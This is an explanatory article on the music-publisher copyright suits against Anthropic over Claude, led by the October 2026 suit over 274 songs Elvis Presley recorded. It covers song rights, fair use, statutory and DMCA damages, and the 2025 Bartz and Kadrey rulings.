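# The Elvis Presley Song Owners' Suit Against Anthropic and the Other Music-Publisher Lawsuits over Claude

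## Song copyright, AI training and the claims publishers can bring

On 23 October 2026, the owners of rights in 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that Anthropic copied the lyrics without permission to develop Claude, and they seek up to $41.1 million on their main claim, according to *Elvis song owners' complaint against Anthropic is now public* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a site that follows AI copyright cases. Anthropic disputes the claims and intends to defend the case, according to Popular AI's *Elvis Presley’s songs put Claude’s training under legal scrutiny* (2026).

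When the Elvis suit was filed, at least six other suits by music publishers against Anthropic were already in the same district. The oldest had begun in Tennessee and moved there later. All of them depend on how US law divides the rights in a song and on what a developer does with text when it builds a model.

### Composition and recording

A piece of recorded music contains two separate works. The composition is the song's music and lyrics, and the sound recording is a particular recorded performance of them. For example, Hugo Peretti, Luigi Creatore and George David Weiss wrote the composition "Can't Help Falling in Love", and Presley made a sound recording of it in 1961. Anyone who records a cover of the song makes a new sound recording of the same composition.

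A song's recording and its composition have separate copyrights, often with different owners. Record labels usually control recordings, while music publishers own or manage the rights in compositions. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* notes that an AI company can face several lawsuits over one song because several parties can hold rights in it.

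The suits against Anthropic concern only compositions, and no plaintiff accuses Claude of imitating a singer's voice or copying a recording. The owner of a composition has the exclusive right to reproduce it, distribute copies, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works, which are new works based on it, such as a translation or a reworded version. A printer who produces a songbook without a licence infringes the copyright in the songs, even though the book contains no sound. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that displays lyrics on a screen and to a company that stores them in a text file. In its *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), from its suit of March 2026, the music publisher BMG accuses Anthropic of violating several of these rights by copying its compositions, distributing them and preparing derivative works from them.

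### How lyrics reach a language model

Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, a developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, filters out duplicates and junk, and splits the rest into tokens. The training software then gives the model a stretch of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. After "Twinkle, twinkle, little", for instance, the text continues with "star". If the model gave "star" a low probability, the software adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. It repeats this step across trillions of tokens. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as sample conversations, which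 turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

Training produces a set of numerical weights, and songs cannot be read directly from them. Even so, a model can memorise a passage well enough to reproduce it almost word for word. This is most likely for passages that occur many times in the training text, and the lyrics of a hit song appear on many web pages. Developers use guardrails, which include filters and additional training, to try to stop models from reproducing protected text.

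Four collections of text come up repeatedly in the complaints. Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages, including lyrics sites, that a non-profit of the same name has gathered since the late 2000s. The Pile is a collection of mostly English text that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, assembled from 22 smaller datasets and released at the end of 2020. One of its parts, YouTube Subtitles, holds the captions of YouTube videos, which for a music video may well be the song's lyrics. Another, Books3, holds the text of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site, and songbooks and music biographies can also contain lyrics.

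According to PPC Land's *Music publishers sue Anthropic for 3 billion over pirated songs*, the publishers in one of the suits allege that Anthropic trains each new Claude model from scratch on freshly copied text. They say the text comes from scraped websites, scanned physical books and datasets compiled by others, including The Pile and Common Crawl.

Some plaintiffs also allege that Anthropic torrented books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a large pirate library. Torrenting means downloading through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users usually upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. According to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic* (2026), the publisher Round Hill alleges that hundreds of the books contained its lyrics and compositions.

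A song's presence in a dataset does not show that Anthropic trained Claude on that song. A developer may use only part of a dataset, or filter out the page that contains the song. Popular AI points out that connecting a particular lyric to a particular training run requires internal material such as training logs, dataset snapshots and acquisition records.

### Training copies, library copies and output copies

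A training copy is a copy of a text made to train a model. A developer may make several training copies of one lyric as it collects the text, cleans it and converts it into tokens. In the oldest of the music suits, the publishers alleged that Anthropic copied lyrics when it first took in the data and again during fine-tuning, and that Claude's answers contained near-identical copies, according to Knowing Machines' *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2023), a case note from a research project on AI training data.

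A library copy is one that a company keeps in a general store of texts, whether or not it ever trains a model on it. If a company downloads a million books, selects a tenth of them for training and keeps the rest in case they prove useful, the rest are only library copies. IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic* (2026) reports the publishers' allegation that Anthropic torrented their works to build a vast central library of written texts. A plaintiff can also argue that torrenting distributes a work as well as reproducing it when the downloader uploads pieces of the file at the same time.

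An output copy is protected text that the model reproduces in an answer to a user. The useful evidence is the exact prompt, the full answer and the model version. Without these, it is hard to tell whether a lyric came from training, a web page the model had just looked up, or the user's own message. The match need not be exact, because a rewrite that stays close enough to the original can infringe the owner's right over derivative works.

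Plaintiffs tend to allege more than one of these acts. For example, Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that both the copies used to train Claude and the copies in its output infringe.

The separation matters because courts have ruled differently on different copies. In June 2025, in a case book authors brought against Anthropic, a judge in the same district held that training Claude on their books was fair use but that keeping pirated books in a central library was not. A plaintiff who loses on training may therefore still win on storage or outputs, and proving one of the three claims does not settle the others.

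### Fair use

Fair use is the US defence that allows some copying without a licence. The defendant has to establish it, and the judge looks at the particular use in question, so a finding about training copies does not carry over automatically to output copies. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, which courts weigh together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A critic who quotes a verse in order to discuss it has a better case than a website that prints the verse for people to sing along to.
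2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A lyric is imaginative writing, and copying it is harder to justify than copying a table of chart positions.
3. The amount and importance of the part used, compared with the whole work. Two lines are a tenth of a twenty-line song, and they weigh more heavily if they are the hook of the chorus.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work or on its value. If a chatbot prints complete lyrics on request, people have less reason to visit a lyrics site that pays the publisher for a licence.

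Under the first factor, courts also ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it gives the copied material a new purpose or character. Much of the argument about AI training is over whether it meets this test. A developer can say that it copies lyrics to extract patterns of language, not to let people read or sing them. Publishers can answer that the resulting product also writes lyrics. Under the fourth factor, as Knowing Machines noted, the publishers in the oldest suit relied on an existing market in which lyrics sites take licences for the lyrics they collect.

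### What a court can award

A copyright owner who wins may claim their actual loss plus the profits the infringer made from the infringement. Either is hard to prove when the infringer copied one song among billions of pages. Section 504 of the Copyright Act (*17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*) lets the owner choose statutory damages instead, which require no proof of loss, at any time before final judgment.

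Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, according to the law-book chapter *Statutory Damages*. If the owner proves that the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer proves that the infringement was innocent, the minimum falls to $200. The court awards the amount it considers just within those limits.

Notes printed with the statute in the U.S. Code explain that one infringer owes a single award per work, however many separate acts of infringement the suit involves. If Anthropic copied a lyric for training, kept it in a library and reproduced it in a thousand answers, the owner could still collect only once for that song. A song with several owners or several registered copyrights also brings only one award. The amount at stake therefore depends largely on the number of songs. For 500 songs, the ordinary range is $375,000 to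 $15 million, and willful infringement raises the ceiling to $75 million. The Elvis owners reach their $41.1 million by multiplying 274 by the maximum award. Another rule treats all parts of a compilation as a single work, so a defendant can argue that songs from one album or songbook should count once.

Two more claims come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 forbids circumvention, or getting around a technical measure that controls access to a work. A login or paywall on a licensed lyrics site might count as one. The U.S. Code's *Civil remedies* provision sets statutory damages at $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention.

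Section 1202 protects copyright management information, the details that identify a work, such as its title, writer, owner and terms of use. Damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The claim is harder to prove because the statute sets two tests of the defendant's state of mind. For example, a developer's software might strip headers and footers from web pages before training, and the songwriters' names with them. The plaintiff would have to show that the developer removed the names intentionally and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement.

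Neither of these claims is limited to one award per work. If a plaintiff proved one section 1202 violation for each of 500 songs, the award would be between $1.25 million and $12.5 million, in addition to any damages for the copying itself. A court may reduce or cancel the award if the violator proves that it did not know and had no reason to believe that it was breaking the law.

### From complaint to judgment

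A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which contains allegations that no court has yet ruled on. Plaintiffs often make allegations "on information and belief", which means they believe something is true but don't know it first-hand. In their January 2026 complaint, Universal Music Publishing (2026) and the other plaintiffs pleaded from personal knowledge about their own affairs and on information and belief about everything else. They had little choice, because Anthropic holds the records of how it trained Claude. Plaintiffs see such records, if at all, in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions.

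Before that, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, arguing that a claim should fail even if every alleged fact is true, for example because the complaint leaves out something the law requires. The judge does not weigh evidence at this point. Judges often dismiss claims "with leave to amend", which means the plaintiff may file a corrected complaint. In the oldest music suit, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025), the judge dismissed some of the publishers' claims with leave to amend. The publishers filed an amended complaint, and Anthropic moved to dismiss the same claims again.

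Summary judgment is a ruling without trial on points where the essential facts are not in dispute. Either side may ask for it, and it usually comes after discovery. In April 2026, Anthropic asked the court for summary judgment that its use of song lyrics to train Claude was fair use, according to a Reuters report that Currier (2026) reposted in *Anthropic seeks pivotal court win in music publisher lawsuit over AI training*.

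### The music suits by date

The oldest suit began in a federal court in Nashville, as Radio X reported, and later moved to California. The counts for the two Concord cases come from IPWatchdog, and those for BMG and for Sony and Warner come from Axios.

| Filed | Plaintiffs | Number of works |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Concord, Universal and ABKCO (the first Concord case) | 499 |
| 28 January 2026 | Concord, Universal and ABKCO (the second Concord case) | 714 in one list, 20,517 in another |
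| 17 March 2026 | BMG | 493 |
| 17 August 2026 | Round Hill Music | 500, as a representative sample |
| 28 August 2026 | Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell | "tens of thousands" |
| By October 2026 | Reservoir | songs from its catalogue |
| 23 October 2026 | Owners of songs that Elvis Presley recorded | 274 |

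## The Elvis suit: who sued, over which rights and for how much

The Elvis suit is *ABG EPE IP LLC et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, case number 5:26-cv-12473. Popular AI counts seven plaintiffs, and PayAuthors names them. ABG EPE IP LLC holds the Presley rights of its owner, Authentic Brands Group, which buys and licenses famous names. The others are two music publishers, Abilene Music and Raleigh Music Publishing; one individual, Jason Simeon Aberbach; and three trusts connected with the Aberbach family and with Luigi Creatore, one of the writers of "Can't Help Falling in Love".

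The plaintiffs' lead lawyer is Richard Busch, who also filed the Round Hill and Reservoir suits, according to PayAuthors' *Elvis Presley's rights holders sue Anthropic over 274 songs* (2026).

### How these owners came to hold the songs

Presley wrote very little of what he sang. WPXI's *Owners of Elvis Presley’s music sue Anthropic over use of songs* (2026) lists "Don't Be Cruel", "All Shook Up" and "Return to Sender" among the songs in the suit. Otis Blackwell wrote or co-wrote all three. Recording someone else's song gives a singer no rights in the composition, and Presley got his share through a business arrangement.

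In 1955, when Presley moved from Sun Records to RCA, the publisher Hill and Range set up a company called Elvis Presley Music. Presley owned half of it, and Jean and Julian Aberbach, the brothers who ran Hill and Range, owned the other half. A sister company, Gladys Music, followed. A writer who wanted Presley to record a song usually had to place it with one of these companies, and often had to give up part of the writer's royalties too. Blackwell shared the credit for "Don't Be Cruel" and "All Shook Up" with Presley under this kind of arrangement.

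Presley's business interests later passed to his daughter, Lisa Marie, who sold most of them in 2005. Authentic Brands acquired them in 2013. The Aberbach names among the plaintiffs suggest that part of the brothers' interest has stayed in their family.

US copyright in a song published between 1931 and 1977 generally lasts 95 years, so "Don't Be Cruel", from 1956, is protected until the end of 2051. For songs of that age, the term had two parts, an initial 28 years and a renewal. If a writer died before the renewal date, the renewal right went to the writer's family, even if the writer had already promised it to a publisher. Careful publishers therefore asked the family to sign as well.

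That happened with "Can't Help Falling in Love". In 1983 Hugo Peretti, another of its three writers, and his wife and daughters signed his interest in the renewal over to the Aberbach brothers. He died in 1986, three years before the song came up for renewal. One of the daughters later tried to end the deal, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Authentic Brands. Each writer's share of a song can have a different owner, and the remaining writer, George David Weiss, is probably why Abilene Music is in the suit, since that company has also co-owned his "What a Wonderful World".

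Reports of the suit do not list which of the 274 songs each of the seven plaintiffs claims. This matters because only the owner of an exclusive right in a song can sue for infringement of that right. Both the holder of the legal title and a writer who gave up the title in return for royalties count as owners. Anthropic can ask the plaintiffs to prove their ownership song by song, which may require contracts, renewals and wills that go back seventy years.

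The list also covers only part of Presley's repertoire. He recorded roughly 700 songs, and some, such as the hymn "Amazing Grace", are in the public domain.

### No claim over Presley's recordings or likeness

Several early reports described the case differently. Engadget's *Elvis Presley's estate is suing Anthropic over copyright infringement* (Dent, 2026) and The A.V. Club's *Anthropic sued for allegedly stealing from The King* named the singer's estate as the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Elvis Presley Estate Licensor Sues Anthropic Over Songs* (2026), which relayed the Guardian's account, described Authentic Brands as the owner of Presley's "music and likeness". World IP Review's *Elvis Presley rightsholders claim Anthropic copied “iconic” collection* referred to "274 Elvis tracks".

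Calling the plaintiffs Presley's "estate" is imprecise, because Authentic Brands is a company that bought Presley's rights and the other six plaintiffs hold their own interests. "Tracks" is also imprecise, because it suggests recordings, which belong to RCA, now a label of Sony Music, and Sony Music is not a plaintiff.

The plaintiffs make three claims, all under federal law and all about the songs: copyright infringement, circumvention of access controls, and removal of copyright management information. They make no claim over Presley's likeness. The right to control the commercial use of a person's name, face or voice comes mainly from state law. Tennessee, where Presley lived, strengthened its protection for voices in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which is aimed at AI imitations, but the plaintiffs do not sue under it. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*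 correctly describes the plaintiffs as owners of copyrights in songs that Presley recorded.

### The infringement claim

To win on infringement, the plaintiffs must prove that they own valid copyrights and that Anthropic copied protected parts of the songs. They allege copying in Claude's training, in a stored library and in Claude's output. According to PayAuthors' summary, they allege that Anthropic scraped lyrics from the web into a permanent central library, which it used to train Claude, and torrented books containing the lyrics from Library Genesis. They also say that Claude still produces near-copies of the songs despite its guardrails.

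Some of the copies that Claude allegedly produced are rewrites that keep a song's structure and hooks but change many of the words. The plaintiffs call these "unlicensed derivative works" (Kreps, 2026, *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission*).

Popular AI reports a further allegation, that each new Claude model itself contains unauthorised copies. If a court agreed, each newly trained model would count as another copy of the songs, and it would be infringing material even if Claude never printed a lyric. Under the Copyright Act, an object counts as a copy if a person can perceive or reproduce the work from it with the help of a machine. Model weights could therefore qualify even though nobody can read "All Shook Up" in them, just as a compressed file of a song does.

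Under that definition, the answer may differ from song to song. If Claude can recite all of "Can't Help Falling in Love" without looking it up, the plaintiffs can argue that the lyric is stored in the weights in some form. They would have much less evidence for an obscure film song that Claude cannot reproduce.

Popular AI points out that the list of 274 songs identifies the copyrights the plaintiffs are asserting but does not by itself prove that Anthropic copied each song. The plaintiffs can win damages only for songs on which they prove infringement. If they proved it for only 60 songs, for instance, the maximum award would fall from $41.1 million to $9 million.

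### The claim over logins and paywalls

In the second claim, under section 1201, the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic circumvented access barriers to get the lyrics. According to PayAuthors, these barriers were logins, paywalls, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep automated programs out) and similar measures on licensed lyrics sites and streaming services.

They have to establish several things:

- There was a technological measure that controlled access to one of their songs. The statute covers a measure that, in ordinary operation, requires information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. A login fits easily, since the password is the required information.
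- Anthropic circumvented the measure, which includes decrypting a work and also avoiding, bypassing, removing or disabling the measure.
- Anthropic had no authority from the copyright owner to do so.
- The plaintiffs suffered an injury from the violation. The sites that ran the logins and paywalls are separate businesses, so the song owners need to connect the breach to harm of their own.

If a licensed lyrics service showed full lyrics only to subscribers and a company's software obtained the page by exploiting a flaw in the subscription check, that would look like circumvention. If the service left the page open to everyone, there would be no access control to circumvent, even if its terms of use prohibited scraping. Many cases fall between these two. A site may let anyone read its pages but show a CAPTCHA to a visitor who requests hundreds in a minute. The owners can argue that solving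 the CAPTCHA is a process required for access, and a defendant can answer that the site gives the lyrics to anyone and was only limiting traffic.

The plaintiffs' account of where the lyrics came from also makes their section 1201 claim harder to prove. Popular AI reports that they trace some of the lyrics to Common Crawl and The Pile. Downloading a lyric from an archive does not involve getting past a login on the original site, so songs that Anthropic obtained only this way give the claim less support. The plaintiffs need evidence that Anthropic, or someone acting for it, bypassed a particular barrier, and the best evidence would be records of Anthropic's web-crawling software.

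Apple is already contesting a similar claim from a group of YouTube creators, who accused it of breaking the same statute by scraping millions of videos to train language models. Apple replied that they had sued under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. For barriers that control access to a work, section 1201 forbids both circumvention and the sale of tools for circumvention. For barriers that merely prevent copying by someone who already has access, it forbids only making and supplying the tools. A script that disables copy and paste on an open lyrics page is the second kind of barrier, so defeating it would not violate section 1201. The Elvis plaintiffs refer to logins and paywalls, which gives them a stronger claim than an owner whose work anyone could view.

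The claim could matter more than its modest damages suggest, because fair use may not be a defence to it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a copyright owner can win an access-control claim without showing that the circumvention led to infringement. The court did not decide whether fair use could be a defence. Anthropic might therefore show that training on lyrics was lawful and still have to defend how it obtained them.

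The third claim, under section 1202, is that Anthropic removed copyright management information from the lyrics. BMG makes the same kind of claim in its earlier suit.

### How the sums add up

Press reports of what the plaintiffs want range from about $41 million to nearly $50 million. WPXI and Kreps give the maximum for the infringement claim alone, and Euronews' *Why are Elvis Presley rightsholders suing AI company Anthropic?* (2026) rounds it to "more than $40million". Law360 gives "nearly $50 million", which is close to the total for all three claims. The table shows the range for each claim if the plaintiffs proved one violation for every song.

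| Claim | Per song | For 274 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement, ordinary range | $750 to $30,000 | $205,500 to $8.22 million |
| Infringement, maximum if willful | $150,000 | $41.1 million |
| Circumvention (section 1201) | $200 to $2,500 | $54,800 to $685,000 |
| Removal of copyright management information (section 1202) | $2,500 to $25,000 | $685,000 to $6.85 million |

The three maximums add up to about $48.6 million. At the ordinary minimums, the same 274 violations of each kind would bring $945,300.

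Most of that spread depends on whether the infringement was willful. If it wasn't, the main claim can yield at most $8.22 million, a fifth of the headline figure. A plaintiff usually proves willfulness by showing that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. The Elvis owners stress that Claude kept infringing after earlier plaintiffs had sued Anthropic and the company had introduced guardrails. Anthropic could reply that it reasonably believed its copying was fair use, though that is easier to argue about training than about downloading books from a pirate library.

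The total could be higher or lower than $48.6 million, because the law counts the second and third claims by violation rather than by song. If a single breach of one site's login exposed all 274 lyrics, Anthropic could argue that it owes at most $2,500 under section 1201. The plaintiffs could answer that each locked page Anthropic opened was a separate violation, and that some songs were locked on several sites.

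WPXI reports that the plaintiffs have asked for a jury. That could affect the amount of damages, because the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures* (1998) that either side has a right to have a jury set statutory damages. In that case, a station owner had broadcast 440 television episodes without a licence. The trial judge awarded $20,000 an episode, or $8.8 million. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, a jury awarded $72,000 an episode, or $31.68 million.

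### The orders sought and Anthropic's reply

Besides money, the plaintiffs want an injunction, an accounting of the material Anthropic used in training, and the impoundment (court custody) or destruction of unauthorised copies, according to Popular AI. An accounting would be useful even if they recovered little money, since they cannot tell which of their songs Anthropic used or where it got them.

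Destroying a folder of downloaded books or a stored file of lyrics is simple, but a destruction order would be far more serious if it reached the model. Popular AI notes that the request may extend to datasets and model infrastructure, and the Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them. The allegation that every Claude model contains copies of the songs could matter most for this remedy. The weights contain no file for "Don't Be Cruel" that an engineer could delete, so Anthropic might have to retrain the model without the song or try to suppress what the model had learned about it.

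However, a court would have discretion over such an order even if it found infringement. To get a permanent injunction, the plaintiffs would have to show that they had suffered irreparable harm and that money could not make up for it. The judge would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Anthropic could point out that 274 songs are a tiny part of what Claude learned from and that publishers routinely license lyrics for a fee. An order to delete stored files and improve the guardrails would be much easier to justify than one to destroy a model that many people use.

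An Anthropic representative gave the company's denial to the New York Times on 25 October, two days after the filing, WPXI reports. The company had not filed an answer by 28 October, according to PayAuthors. Under federal rules, a defendant has 21 days to respond after formal delivery of the complaint. If Anthropic agrees to skip formal delivery, as large companies often do, it will have 60 days from the plaintiffs' request, which would put the deadline no earlier than 22 December 2026.

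## The 2025 book rulings that the music suits rely on

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but storing pirated ones was not. The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had brought the suit, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic will probably rely on the ruling in its answer to the Elvis complaint. In the music suits, it cites what Alsup said about training, while the publishers cite his statements on piracy.

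### How Anthropic collected its books

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3 in early 2021, around the time the company began. That June he took at least five million copies of books from LibGen. In July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from a similar site, the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that the company knew these books were pirated. For legal reasons, it later grew less keen to train on them, but it kept the files.

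In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another source. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences, then let the talks lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Anthropic put all the downloads and scans into what it called a research library. Engineers chose different parts of it to train different models. Anthropic also kept pirated books that it never used for training.

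### Alsup's ruling on each kind of copy

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only for training and that every step shared that purpose. Alsup disagreed, treating training, scanning and the storage of pirated files as separate uses and applying the four fair-use factors to each.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of bought books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
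| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount used | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup considered the purpose of training highly transformative. People buy books to read them, whereas Anthropic copied them to work out statistical relationships between fragments of text, so that a model could write something new. He compared this to the way people learn, since readers may have to pay for a book but don't pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors argued that the finished models had memorised their books almost word for word. Alsup accepted this for the sake of argument, but it didn't change his conclusion because Anthropic's filters kept the memorised text from reaching users.

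The filters mattered to the third factor as well. Anthropic had copied entire books, which normally counts against a defendant, but Alsup gave more weight to how much of each book the public could then read. Nobody alleged that Claude had revealed any of the books' text. He also accepted that a model needs so much text that using any particular book was reasonable, even though Anthropic could have trained without it.

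The authors argued that Claude would harm their market by bringing an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. The authors also argued that Anthropic had deprived them of fees for training licences. Alsup assumed that a market for these licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. If other judges agree, a music publisher cannot defeat fair use just by showing that it would have charged for training. This reasoning does not cover the fees that lyrics sites already pay to display lyrics.

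Alsup approved the scanning for a narrower reason. Anthropic had bought each book and was free to keep it. Scanning replaced the paper copy with a digital one that took up less space and was easier to search, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared the scans outside the company. Under this reasoning, a music publisher would have trouble objecting if Anthropic had bought a songbook, scanned it and destroyed the paper copy.

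The pirated files were different because Anthropic had kept them after deciding never to train on them. Alsup held that building a general-purpose library was a separate use, and that each pirated copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought. Buying the same book later did not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. He did not need to decide that point, so it carries less weight than the rest.

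Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so Alsup did not enter judgment against it. He refused to excuse the pirated copies and ordered a trial on them and on damages.

### Issues the authors' case did not raise

The authors never alleged that Claude had given a user an infringing copy of their books, which Alsup noted several times. He wrote that if the outputs had been infringing, "Authors would have a different case". His findings on the amount used and on market harm both depended partly on the absence of such output. The music publishers do allege infringing output, so they can argue that his conclusion about training does not apply to lyrics.

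The authors also sued only over reproduction. They did not claim that Anthropic had distributed their books by torrenting or prepared derivative works from them. Music publishers have made both claims.

Every copy that Alsup ruled on came from a pirate library or a bought book. He noted that Anthropic might also have picked up parts of the authors' books from websites, but neither side had raised the issue. The plaintiffs in the Elvis suit say that Anthropic scraped many of their lyrics from the web, so the two sides will have to argue over whether a scraped lyrics page is more like a bought book or a pirated file.

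### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic and the authors agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, so the trial never took place. Alsup had allowed the authors to represent other owners of the pirated books, which meant Anthropic could have owed hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

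The settlement covers 482,460 listed works at about $3,000 each, before costs and fees. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of them. The money for unclaimed works goes to the other claimants, and Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites an estimate that each claimed work will therefore bring $3,127, which the author and publisher often share. A payment of $3,000 is four times the ordinary statutory minimum and one-fiftieth of the maximum for willful infringement. At that rate, the 274 songs in the Elvis suit would bring $822,000.

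In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books before 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over Claude's output and over later conduct. Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, except any it is legally required to keep as evidence (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026).

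Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of those two collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of both. Both accounts can be true if those models were never released commercially. Music publishers may therefore find songbooks in the two collections useful mainly as evidence about library copies, on which Alsup ruled against Anthropic. The statement does not cover Books3.

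The settlement covers books, and its definition of a book does not mention songbooks or lyrics. A book is any work with an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent, whose owner registered the copyright within set time limits. A songbook could qualify if it was on the settlement's list of works. However, the list identifies works by their copyright registration numbers, and a song often has a separate registration from any book that prints it. A music publisher can therefore argue that it still has its claims over a song even if the owner of a songbook containing it has taken the $3,000. This could matter to Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, who allege in their *Complaint* (2026) that the torrented books contained lyrics and sheet music for at least hundreds of their songs.

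The court counted 350 valid opt-outs from the settlement, covering 1,802 works, and some of the owners who opted out have sued Anthropic separately. In August 2026, two groups of lawyers who were not appointed to represent the class challenged the ruling on fees, and a class member filed a notice of appeal over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. Writer Beware reports that the class member's appeal could delay payment, but none of the grounds it describes concerns fair use.

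After the final approval, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Reuters that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". That overstates its authority, because the case settled before any appeals court reviewed the ruling, and one district judge's decision does not bind another, even in the same courthouse.

### Kadrey v. Meta and the flooded market

Another judge in the district disagreed with part of Alsup's reasoning two days later. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta, which had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and used them to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

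Chhabria considered the effect on the market to be the most important of the four factors, and he described three ways in which training might cause harm:

- The model might reproduce the books, so that people could read them without paying. The evidence did not support this. Even with prompts designed to extract memorised text, neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books.
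- The authors might lose fees for training licences. Like Alsup, Chhabria held that this loss does not count. Any copyright owner could claim to have lost the fee for the very use in dispute, so the factor would favour the owner in every case.
- The model might help people produce so many competing works that the originals lose sales, even if none of the new works infringes. Chhabria called this market dilution, and he thought it would often win the case for the copyright owner.

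If someone buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, the human author loses a sale. Courts have rarely had to consider this kind of harm in copyright cases because a single similar book does little damage to another, but a language model can quickly produce millions. Chhabria therefore rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write, since no child could turn out competing books that fast.

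Meta won because the authors had hardly argued dilution, which they did not mention in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3, and the authors replied with only a brief discussion of AI-written books on Amazon. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with these authors' books in particular, and how many sales they took. He also wanted a comparison with a model trained without copyrighted books, because only the additional harm would be due to the copying. He stressed that the result applied only to these thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

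The theory could apply well to songwriters. Chhabria included songs among the works that AI could produce in endless quantities, and a model can write a lyric far faster than a novel. An advertiser who once paid a lyricist for a jingle might now use Claude instead. But publishers would need evidence that this was happening and that training on lyrics had made Claude a better competitor.

The dilution argument is weaker for famous songs. Chhabria doubted that AI-written mysteries would take many readers from Agatha Christie, though he thought they might keep the next Christie from being noticed. Someone who wants "Don't Be Cruel" is unlikely to accept a new lyric about a cold-hearted lover instead. The owners of the Elvis songs would probably find dilution harder to prove than a publisher whose writers are still trying to place new work.

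The two judges also differed on piracy. Chhabria held that Meta's downloading was fair use too, because it had to be judged in light of its eventual purpose, training. The judges differed partly because they had different evidence. Alsup had proof that Anthropic kept pirated books it had decided never to train on, while the plaintiffs in Meta's case could not show that Meta had downloaded any copies for another purpose. A publisher that wants to rely on Alsup's ruling about the library therefore needs similar evidence about its own songs.

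Chhabria did not decide whether Meta had also distributed books by uploading pieces of them while torrenting. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download finished, but apparently not during it. Because the distribution claim remained open, the June 2025 order was not a final judgment, which a losing party usually needs before it can appeal.

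## The 2023 lyrics case by Concord, Universal and ABKCO

The first Concord case began on 18 October 2023, twenty months before Judge Alsup ruled on the authors' books. Unlike the authors, the publishers also claim that Claude reproduced protected text for its users. The plaintiffs are Concord, six Universal companies, and ABKCO, which holds rights in songs by Sam Cooke and by Mick Jagger and Keith Richards. They sued in Nashville, where Concord has its headquarters, over 500 songs, later reduced to 499. Reuters thought it was probably the first suit over the use of lyrics in AI training, according to The Lawyer Mag's *AI company Anthropic agrees to chatbot 'guardrails' in lyrics lawsuit*.

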